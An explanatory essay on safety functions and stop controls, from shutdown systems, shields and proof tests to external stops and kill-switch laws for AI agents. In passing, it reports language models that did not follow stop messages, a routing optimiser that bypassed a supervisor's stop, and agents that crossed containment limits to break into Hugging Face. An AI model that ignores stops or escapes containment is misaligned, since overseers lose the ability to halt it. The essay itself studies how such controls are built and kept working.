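Suppose a control system fills a tank with petrol, and once every 10 years on average its level sensor sticks, so it keeps pumping into a full tank. A separate shutdown system, with its own sensor and valve, fails to act 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows once every 1,000 years on average. If the shutdown system used the control system's sensor, it would receive the same false reading, and the tank would overflow once every 10 years on average. The shared-sensor design is cheaper and works just as well whenever the sensor is not stuck.

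Separation also has to cover who can change the settings. The control system may read the shutdown system's measurements, but it should not be able to change the shutdown limits. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its computer network and tried to reprogram them. The controllers had a key switch to block new programs, but someone had left the switch in the position that allowed reprogramming.

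An optimiser can still weaken the protection without touching the shutdown system, by running the plant in a way that makes shutdowns necessary more often. Suppose a program saves money by keeping the tank fuller. Small errors now bring the level to the shutdown limit once a year instead of once in ten years. The shutdown system still fails 1 time in 100, so the tank overflows every 100 years on average instead of every 1,000. The engineers chose the shutdown system assuming a certain rate of emergencies, and they need to check that rate again whenever the plant's operation changes.

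ISO 13850 protects the emergency stop on factory machines by requiring it to take priority over the machine's other functions. If a person presses the button while the software is commanding the machine to run, the machine stops, whatever the lost output is worth. The standard allows the machine either to cut the power to its motors at once or to use the power to brake and then cut it. A heavy drum that would coast for a minute without power may stop sooner if its motor brakes it.

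### A reserve requirement on a power grid

Some safety functions use the same equipment as production, so separate hardware does not suit them. Power grids, for example, keep some generating capacity in reserve to replace a failed power station or meet a jump in demand. A generator cannot sell its full output and also hold part of it in reserve, so the program that plans generation has to plan the reserve too.

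Suppose demand is 100 megawatts (MW). Unit A can supply up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour and is the only unit that can respond fast enough to provide reserve. Unit B costs $50 per megawatt-hour. The grid operator requires 20 MW of reserve.

| | Unit A produces | Unit B produces | Reserve on A | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 100 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | $2,000 |
| With the rule | 80 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW | $2,600 |

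The rule costs $600 an hour, or $30 for each megawatt of reserve. Economists call this $30 the rule's shadow price, the amount the optimiser would gain each hour if the operator relaxed the rule by one unit. Here, requiring one megawatt less reserve moves a megawatt of production from B to A and saves the $30 difference in cost.

The program cannot achieve this gain because the rule is a hard constraint, which excludes any plan with less than 20 MW of reserve. If the rule were instead a penalty of $25 per missing megawatt, the program would drop the reserve and incur the penalty.

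The shadow price shows people where a safety rule will come under pressure. If every hour were like this one, the reserve would cost about $5.3 million a year, enough to attract the attention of anyone looking for savings. The shadow price also changes with demand and fuel prices. When demand is 80 MW or less, unit A can meet all of it and still hold back 20 MW, so the rule costs nothing. If more expensive fuel raises B's price to $100, the shadow price rises to $80. A rule that nobody objects to in spring may therefore become the most expensive one during a cold week in winter.

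The shadow price does not include the reserve's value. If a blackout costs $10 million, the reserve pays for itself as long as it prevents at least one about every two years. How often it prevents one has to be estimated from records of power station failures, because the program's fuel prices contain no information about blackouts.

A hard constraint can also be impossible to meet. If unit B breaks down while demand is 100 MW, no plan can both supply every customer and keep 20 MW in reserve. Someone has to decide in advance whether to disconnect customers or use up the reserve. Grid operators often set a very high price on missing reserve, so that the program uses the reserve only as a last resort. This price is a penalty, not a hard constraint, and it protects the reserve only while it stays far above any ordinary saving from using the reserve.

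### A simple controller behind a complex one

The software that performs best is often too complicated to prove safe. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) proposes a way to use it anyway, called the simplex design. Engineers pair the complex controller with a simple one that they can verify, and the simple one takes over before the complex one can do harm. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated normal flight controls with a secondary controller that uses the control laws of the older 747.

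The decision about which controller is in charge repeats many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the situation that the action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over now, while it still can.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, in which time the car covers 2 metres. With 45 metres left, the monitor lets the complex controller carry on, because 43 metres will remain at the next check. It does the same with 43 metres left, because 41 will remain. With 41 metres left, waiting for another check would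 leave only 39, so the monitor switches to the simple controller, which stops the car 1 metre short of the obstacle.

The proof has to cover the monitor, its predictions and the brakes, but not the complex controller, which could be a learning program. If a wet road limits braking to only 4 metres per second squared, the monitor still doesn't brake until 41 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h.

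Boeing's limit on how far MCAS may move the stabiliser follows similar reasoning, with the pilots in the place of the simple controller.

Researchers who put such a monitor around a learning program call it a shield, or run-time assurance. Some shields switch to a backup controller, as in Sha's design. Others change the program's action by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. The second method makes smaller changes, but it intervenes earlier, and it more often restricts what the program can try.

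### Does a learning program come to rely on its shield?

A shield stops a program's worst mistakes from taking effect during training, so the program may not learn to avoid them. To test this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 programs for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). The programs had to balance a pendulum or dock one simulated spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres away and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the two spacecraft get closer.

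Some programs lost points in training whenever the shield intervened, and others did not. After training, Hamilton and colleagues tested each program 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off. These are the average success rates for one on-policy algorithm with a shield that switches to a backup controller:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
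| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The programs came to rely on the shield only in some cases. On the pendulum, they did equally well without it. In two-dimensional docking, programs trained without a penalty lost 58 percentage points when the shield was turned off. The penalty cut the loss to 27 points, but those programs also did worse with the shield on. Even programs that differed only in their random starting values could differ in whether they depended on the shield. Dependence was more common with on-policy algorithms than with off-policy ones.

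A company that saw only the shielded runs, with their 92 per cent success rate, might conclude that the program had learned to dock and no longer needed the shield. Occasional faults in the shield would matter much less than removing it. If it failed on 1 flight in 100, the success rate would fall only to about 91.4 per cent. Good results with the shield on are compatible with complete dependence on it, so someone has to switch it off in a simulator to find out whether it is still needed.

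There is also evidence that a program keeps some of what it learned with a shield after the shield is removed, though its skill at the task lasts better than its safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), researchers switched off the shield after 1,000 training episodes. The program still did better than one that had never had a shield, because the shield had helped it find the reward at the goal. It did better still when they phased the shield out gradually. But it sometimes broke the safety rules once the shield was gone, and only programs with a permanent shield never did.

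Relying on a shield can also make a system more efficient. The program in *Learning When to Act* (2026) decides how to steer a machine and how long to wait before the next correction, since fewer corrections mean less communication. When the researchers disabled the shield and its penalty on a simulated cart that balances a pole, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, and a measure of how far the cart strayed roughly doubled. Because they removed both together, the result does not separate their effects. It does suggest that a shield's benefits in ordinary operation can make up for its drawbacks, which would give a company a reason to keep it.

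In another version, with a fixed wait, the shield intervened on 80.6 per cent of the pendulum's steps. The learned controller was nominally in charge, but a conventional controller ran the pendulum most of the time. Engineers can easily record the share of steps on which a shield intervenes, and a rising share would warn them that the learned controller was relying on it.

Penalising a program for interventions is reasonable if the program has no way round the control. A shield meets this condition because it checks every action, so the program can avoid interventions only by choosing actions that the shield accepts. The penalty is dangerous when the program can bypass the control, as it could at the port terminal. The supervisor there could stop vehicles on only one of two routes, and the routing program avoided the resulting delays by using the other.

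Hamilton and colleagues found that the most reliable programs had trained in a simulator without a shield, with a penalty for breaking the safety limits. They recommend using a shield together with a penalty when training itself has to be safe, as it does on a real machine. Engineers can also train a program without a shield and add one before the program controls anything real, so that the shield serves as a backup for a program that has learned to operate without it.

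### Stopping an AI agent from outside

The stop mechanism for an AI agent can be inside or outside the agent's own program. An internal one might be an instruction to check for a stop message between steps. It works only if the program reaches the check and the model follows the message. In tests, some language models did not always follow such messages. An agent that can edit files might also be able to edit the instruction.

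An outside stop is a separate program that runs under an account the agent cannot use. It can withdraw the agent's passwords and permissions, freeze its process or end it. The agent's reasoning does not affect the result, just as a machine's software does not affect an emergency stop that cuts the power. It helps to withdraw the permissions first, because any copy of the agent running elsewhere loses them too.

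The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Interruptibility is one of its ten principles. People must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. The report divides the work:

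- Developers build the stop outside the agent's reasoning, as a privilege of the underlying system. They also provide milder measures, such as slowing the agent down, pausing it or isolating it.
- Organisations that use the agent decide how serious a problem has to be before each measure applies.
- Whoever controls the computers on which the agent runs is responsible for undoing its effects where necessary.

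The milder measures let a supervisor act on a doubt with less lost work. Ending an agent's task may waste a day's work, while a ten-minute pause loses only that time, so a supervisor can pause the agent on much weaker evidence. A related principle is that the monitoring that raises such doubts must not depend on the agent's own reports.

The companion report mainly collects existing rules and company practices, and it acknowledges that the evidence for them varies. It covers only agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. This excludes an agent that works exactly as built but pursues the wrong goal, although such an agent would have the strongest incentive to get round a stop.

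OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the work of models across the company's research computers, can stop them quickly, and halts them if the system itself fails.

Engineers have long designed systems to stop when the stop mechanism fails. Shutdown valves, for example, often have a spring that closes them when the power goes out, so a cut cable halts production instead of leaving the plant unprotected. This principle suits research, where a needless stop mostly wastes time. For an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders, a sudden halt could itself be dangerous, so the hospital would need another way to place orders.

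A stop control placed outside the agent is also only as secure as the boundary around the agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed limits meant to contain them. Keeping the stop control in a separate account is therefore not enough if the agent can get into that account.

### A learning program in charge of cooling

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind combined several of these designs when they let a program run the cooling of large buildings, starting with Google's own data centres. Every five minutes, the program read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different settings and chose the ones expected to use the least energy within safety limits. From 2018 it controlled the equipment directly, but operators could take back control at any time.

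*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes this program as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as unconfirmed, because the program may instead have used predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the equipment.

The best-documented case is a later one. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program called BCOOLER, which they tested with the equipment company Trane. One site was a university campus, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER's objective was the energy used by the chiller plant, the machinery that produces cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

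1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 fixed limits on what it could command.
2. For each combination, it predicted the energy use and checked 24 further limits on measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. It discarded any combination that seemed likely to break one.
3. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried another to learn from the result.
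4. The building's own control system checked the choice and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

If no acceptable combination remained, control went back to the building's ordinary controller, which follows fixed rules. The engineers had modified the building's control system so it could switch safely between BCOOLER and the ordinary controller. BCOOLER could not alter the control system's checks. Sometimes the building's system stopped using BCOOLER altogether, which alerted the team to data problems that the automatic checks had missed.

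The two sets of limits gave different levels of protection. BCOOLER could not break the 59 limits on its commands, because it searched only settings within them. The other 24 depended on predictions, so BCOOLER added a margin for its own uncertainty. Suppose the water must stay below 7°C and BCOOLER predicts 6.6°C. It allows the setting if its uncertainty is 0.3 degrees, which brings the total to 6.9°C, but discards it if the uncertainty is 0.5 degrees, which brings the total to 7.1°C. Luo and colleagues thought it was impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements, and they found it very hard to get people to name suitable penalties for breaking them.

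To measure the savings, they alternated daily between BCOOLER and the ordinary controller for three months at each site. They left out the two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less in the other building. It stayed within the 24 limits about as often as the ordinary controller, so the savings do not seem to have come from making people less comfortable. It saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, perhaps because the equipment was then running near full capacity, leaving BCOOLER fewer choices.

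The experiment shows that an optimiser can save a useful amount of energy with the old controller still in place and able to take over. But the old controller ran every second day during the experiment, so staff would soon have noticed if it had stopped working. In a permanent installation it might sit unused for months, and a fault could go unnoticed.

As of 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still treats BCOOLER as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Other projects have used learning programs to control cooling. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS developed one with the Vector Institute, a research centre, for sites where about 40 per cent of the energy goes on cooling equipment. Another took control of a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe in 2020, after training on a simulated copy.

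The Northern European program handled its limits with Lagrangian relaxation. This method penalises the program for breaking each limit and adjusts the penalty during training until the program mostly keeps to the limit. In effect, it searches for the limit's shadow price and uses that as the penalty. This can work well on average, but unlike BCOOLER's 59 limits, it does not rule out violations.

### Where the protection can still fail

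People have to write the limits, and they often get them wrong. BCOOLER's limits were repeatedly too tight. Sometimes they conflicted and left no permitted setting. At other times the ordinary controller did things that BCOOLER was not allowed to do, or both controllers broke a limit that could not reasonably have been met. Building managers can easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to define every such situation mathematically in advance. The team worked with Trane to find out which limits were necessary and relaxed some of the others.

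A limit that is too tight is noticeable because the program stops or saves less energy, but one that is too loose stays unnoticed until something goes wrong, and may even increase savings in the meantime. Suppose a plant starts with ten limits that are too tight and ten that are too loose. A team that investigates only lost savings will loosen the first ten and leave the others, so the plant ends up with less protection than before. The team needs to look for loose limits separately, for example by asking what the worst permitted setting would do on the hottest day of the year.

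Even well-separated systems can fail from a shared cause. The petrol tank with two sensors was meant to overflow once in 1,000 years. Suppose that in 5 per cent of the cases where the control system's sensor sticks, a residue has blocked both sensors. The shutdown system then fails about 6 per cent of the times it is needed, and the tank overflows about every 170 years. Because most of this risk comes from the residue, a more reliable sensor of the same type would hardly help, but one that works on a different principle would help much more.

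The grid's reserve has a similar weakness. The 20 MW held back on unit A exactly replaces unit B's output if B fails, but if A fails, the grid loses both the 80 MW A was producing and the reserve. The plan still satisfies the rule, which requires a set amount of reserve but doesn't require that reserve to survive the loss of the largest generator.

A limit also protects only what it covers. BCOOLER's objective counted the energy used by the chiller plant but not by the fans that blow air through the building. A program with this objective could save 30 kilowatts at the plant by making the water slightly warmer, while the fans needed 40 kilowatts more to keep the rooms cool. The program would then record a saving even though the building used more energy. The temperature limits would not prevent this, because the rooms would stay comfortable.

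The organisation that sets the limits may also be optimising. The program that plans generation cannot drop the 20 MW reserve, but the grid company's managers can change the rule that requires it, and they can see from the rule's shadow price how much they would save.

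## What keeps a safety function from being worn down later?

Managers can weaken a safety function by putting off its upkeep, even if they don't change any rule about it. If nobody has moved a shutdown valve for three years, it may have rusted open, and the plant will run normally until someone needs the valve to close. Engineers look for such faults with proof tests, which periodically check whether a dormant function would still work. These tests interrupt production, so it is tempting to postpone them.

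### The price of a late test

A simple shutdown function has one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, with no spares. Suppose these parts together develop hidden faults that would stop the function from working, at a rate of 2 per million hours. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the chance of such a fault is about 1.75 per cent. It can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. This gives engineers their usual approximation:

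Average probability of failing when needed = rate of hidden dangerous faults × test interval ÷ 2

With a yearly test, the result is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0088. The function would fail about once in every 114 times the plant needed it.

IEC 61511, the standard for shutdown systems in process plants, uses this probability to grade functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. A function at safety integrity level 1 fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Level 2 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and levels 3 and 4 are each ten times stricter than the one below. To qualify for a level, a function must also meet requirements for its design and management.

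The last column below applies these figures to the petrol tank whose ordinary level sensor sticks once every 10 years.

| Upkeep | Average probability of failure | Level | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test | 0.0088 | 2 | 1,100 years |
| Test every four years | 0.035 | 1 | 290 years |
| Yearly test, but bypassed 2% of the time | 0.029 | 1 | 350 years |
| Test every four years and bypassed 2% of the time | 0.054 | 1 | 180 years |

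Two per cent of a year is about a week, so a technician who accidentally leaves a bypass on for a week each year weakens the function nearly as much as a manager who skips three tests out of four. Because this function starts close to the boundary between levels, about 11 hours of bypass a year would also move it to level 1, as would tests that regularly came more than seven weeks late.

Testing more often does not always help. Suppose technicians test the function while the plant is running, and have to bypass it for eight hours each time. With monthly tests, hidden faults contribute 0.0007 to the probability of failure and bypassing the function contributes 0.011. Together these exceed the total for yearly tests, which is 0.0097. The best interval in this example is about four months, with a total of 0.0057. A manager who objects to monthly tests may therefore have a good argument, even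 if the real motive is to save money.

### Taking away the reason to bypass

A plant can schedule its proof tests, but workers bypass a guard when it gets in the way of a job. KANBrief recommends that designers give people little reason to bypass a guard, make bypassing difficult, and detect it when it happens. A coded switch makes it difficult because it responds only to the matching part on its own gate, so a spare magnet will not trigger it. The machine's controller can detect bypassing by checking whether its signals are plausible. If a gate switch has reported "closed" all day while workers cleared six jams behind the gate, someone has probably taped it down.

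KANBrief presents the first measure as the most important. This measure usually requires a safe, slower mode for setting up the machine or clearing a jam. The mode also has to be convenient, because people bypass guards even on machines that have a safe mode, generally because the design blocks their view or limits their pace. If an adjustment takes 2 minutes at full speed and 8 minutes at a quarter of that speed, ten adjustments a shift take an extra hour.

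ISO 14119, the international standard for guards with safety switches, includes a method for finding these problems in advance. The designer lists every task people do at the machine, then asks whether they can do it with the guard working and what they would gain by bypassing the guard, such as a better view, less effort or a faster job. If people cannot do a task with the guard working, the machine needs a new mode or a different guard.

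*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of a related method for machines already in use. Safety staff at four companies, all volunteers, went through a list of 72 possible incentives and marked which ones applied and how strongly. They assessed 46 combinations of a task and a safeguard, and the tool rated the likelihood of bypassing as high for 7, significant for 13, moderate for 24 and low for 2.

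Five of the seven high ratings were for adjusting, programming, clearing jams or troubleshooting. Staff at one company reported that all eight tasks they assessed required people to remove a guard because the machine had no operating mode for the job. Staff at another marked a lack of management commitment for all 21 combinations, which better switches would not fix.

The ratings can show a company which machines to deal with first, but they are opinions about what people are likely to do. Safety staff do not operate the machines, so the researchers advise companies to include operators in the assessment. To find out whether the tool prevents bypassing, someone would have to count bypassed guards before and after a company acted on the results.

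### Permits that expire

Some bypasses are unavoidable, for example while a technician replaces a sensor. Plants can require each bypass to have a permit that states the reason, the temporary protection, the person responsible and the expiry time. When the permit expires, the safety function should come back on automatically or an alarm should sound. An extension should need approval from someone who did not make the original request.

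The time limit matters most for bypasses that people forget. Suppose technicians bypass a function 12 times a year. They need 4 hours each time, but once they forget to end the bypass and it lasts a week. The function is then bypassed for 212 hours that year, including 168 from the forgotten bypass. If every permit expired after 12 hours, the total would be at most 56 hours.

Even 56 hours is five times the most that the shutdown function in the earlier example could have without dropping to level 1. Engineers therefore need to add up the permitted hours and include them in the probability of failure, unless the temporary protection is as good as the original. A supervisor who signs thirty permits a week may stop reading them, and repeated extensions can make a bypass permanent.

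Software companies can apply the same principle to an AI agent's access. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that an agent does not run indefinitely. If everyone forgets about the agent, it loses its access.

### Fewer false stops

An engineer can reduce false stops by raising the limit that triggers a stop or adding a delay, but this also makes the function slower to respond to real danger, as Uber's one-second delay did. Better sensing can avoid this problem. One common design uses three sensors and stops the plant only if at least two of them detect danger.

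If each sensor gives one false alarm a year and staff correct it within 8 hours, two false alarms will overlap about once in 180 years. The design is also more reliable in an emergency. If all the hidden faults in the earlier example were in the sensor, using three sensors would reduce the probability of failure from 0.0088 to about 0.0003. Both results assume that the sensors fail independently. If a residue could block all three, the probability of failure would be much higher.

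Three sensors cost more to buy and test than one, so a company should first find out whether false stops are why people bypass the function. The trial's list of 72 incentives includes false alarms and unnecessary stops, but none of the four companies marked this incentive for any of the 46 combinations. The sample is small, and false stops may matter more in other industries.

### Drills that use the real control

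A proof test may cover only part of a safety function. If technicians press an emergency stop while the motor is off, they find out whether the button works but not whether it stops the motor. Suppose the yearly test of the shutdown function finds 90 per cent of hidden faults, and the rest remain until the plant replaces the equipment after 15 years. The average probability of failure is then 0.021, compared with 0.0088 if the test found every fault, so the function drops to level 1 even though it has passed every test on time.

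In a full drill, people use the override under realistic conditions and check that everything it should stop has stopped. The drill also tests whether they notice the problem in time, know who is allowed to act and can keep essential work going afterwards.

The Homeland Security News Wire commentary *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills" for AI agents. An organisation would order an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The organisation would give the agent access to its systems only once it was sure the agent would obey. Agents that will work as a team should also be drilled as a team. The multi-agent tests by Knecht and colleagues support this advice.

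Confirming a low failure rate takes many drills. A plant would need about 300 in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100. Drills can still help people find broken equipment and staff who are out of practice, but engineers have to estimate small probabilities from the fault records of many similar parts.

Real stops can serve as tests if someone records whether they worked. At the port terminal, the supervisor often stops vehicles at the crossing and would soon notice a broken stop control. Once the routing program sends nearly every vehicle by the other route, the control may go unused for months. Faults can then build up unnoticed, so the terminal needs scheduled tests that it could previously do without.

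### An owner who is not judged on output

Someone has to insist on a test when production is behind schedule, and refuse to extend a permit. A manager whose bonus depends on output is badly placed to do this, and so is one who runs both operations and safety, as at Uber. A company can instead give each safety function a named owner who has a budget for tests and reports to someone outside production.

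The owner can track the number of overdue tests and the hours the safety function is bypassed, neither of which appears in a production report. But if managers judge the owner only on these figures, the owner has an incentive to improve them by approving superficial tests or leaving bypasses out of the log. Someone from outside therefore needs to repeat a few of the tests and check the log against the machines' actual state.

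Outside auditors can lose their independence too. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Experts advising the state have suggested that officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

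### What the law requires

Lawmakers can require a company to have a stop control, to show that it works, or both. The European Union has two laws on the subject. In the United States, Congress is considering the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and a Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. California published proposals in November 2026.

| Law or proposal | Must a stop control exist? | Must someone show that it works? | Position in early December 2026 |
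|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, where appropriate | Before sale, usually by the maker | In force, but this duty applies later |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, for most machines | Before sale, in some cases by an independent body | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Only after the government has ordered action | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | Not in its sponsor's public description | Not passed |
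| California's proposals | Yes | Yes, repeatedly, by independent organisations | Recommendations only |

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems used for hiring and for running essential services. The Act requires, "as appropriate and proportionate", that people overseeing such a system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The maker must test the system and document how people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, but the Act sets no schedule for testing the stop procedure.

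These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that changes its own behaviour after sale must keep to the task and area of movement that its maker defined, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must also record data about its safety decisions, and companies must keep the data for a year. If a safety function relies on machine learning that can change its behaviour, an independent body must assess it before sale, but that assessment cannot detect faults that develop later. Separate EU rules make employers responsible for inspecting work equipment that can become dangerous as it deteriorates.

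The AI Kill Switch Act would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to remain able to stop the system and cut off its users. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and would then have to verify that the company had complied. The act doesn't require companies to test their shutdown controls before such an order, although the department might require it in its rules.

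Under the bill, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that tests its shutdown control and finds a fault, but because the 30 days start only on discovery, it gives companies no reason to look for faults. The department would also have to consider whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup system, which would make a shutdown less disruptive.

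Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out another gap. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill was still in committee on 26 November and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide whether to use a kill switch. In September he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that its open-ended requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a committee to study the risks first,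 but Kennedy thought another study would cause further delay.

California has gone furthest on testing, but it is still only considering the idea. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), he asked them to consider a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself require companies to install one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down fully.

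In the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, state officials recommend that developers of large AI systems show they can shut those systems down in an emergency. Licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess the systems repeatedly and give regulators their unedited findings. The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and would use the least restrictive measure that would work. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the state's emergency service would investigate after every such order and update its guidance. Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, writes that companies would also have to build switches that their own AI systems cannot compromise.

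In Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the lawyer Parag Amin compares a mandatory kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must have. The comparison also supports regular testing, since US workplace rules require employers to inspect portable extinguishers monthly and have them serviced yearly.

Tests of a kill switch should include attempts to misuse it. The Indian Express (2026) reports concerns that hackers could take control of one and shut down a system that people depend on.

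California's recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature meets on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on independent verification and "real shutdown authority". In September, the state passed laws that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors. These organisations and auditors could carry out shutdown tests if lawmakers require them.
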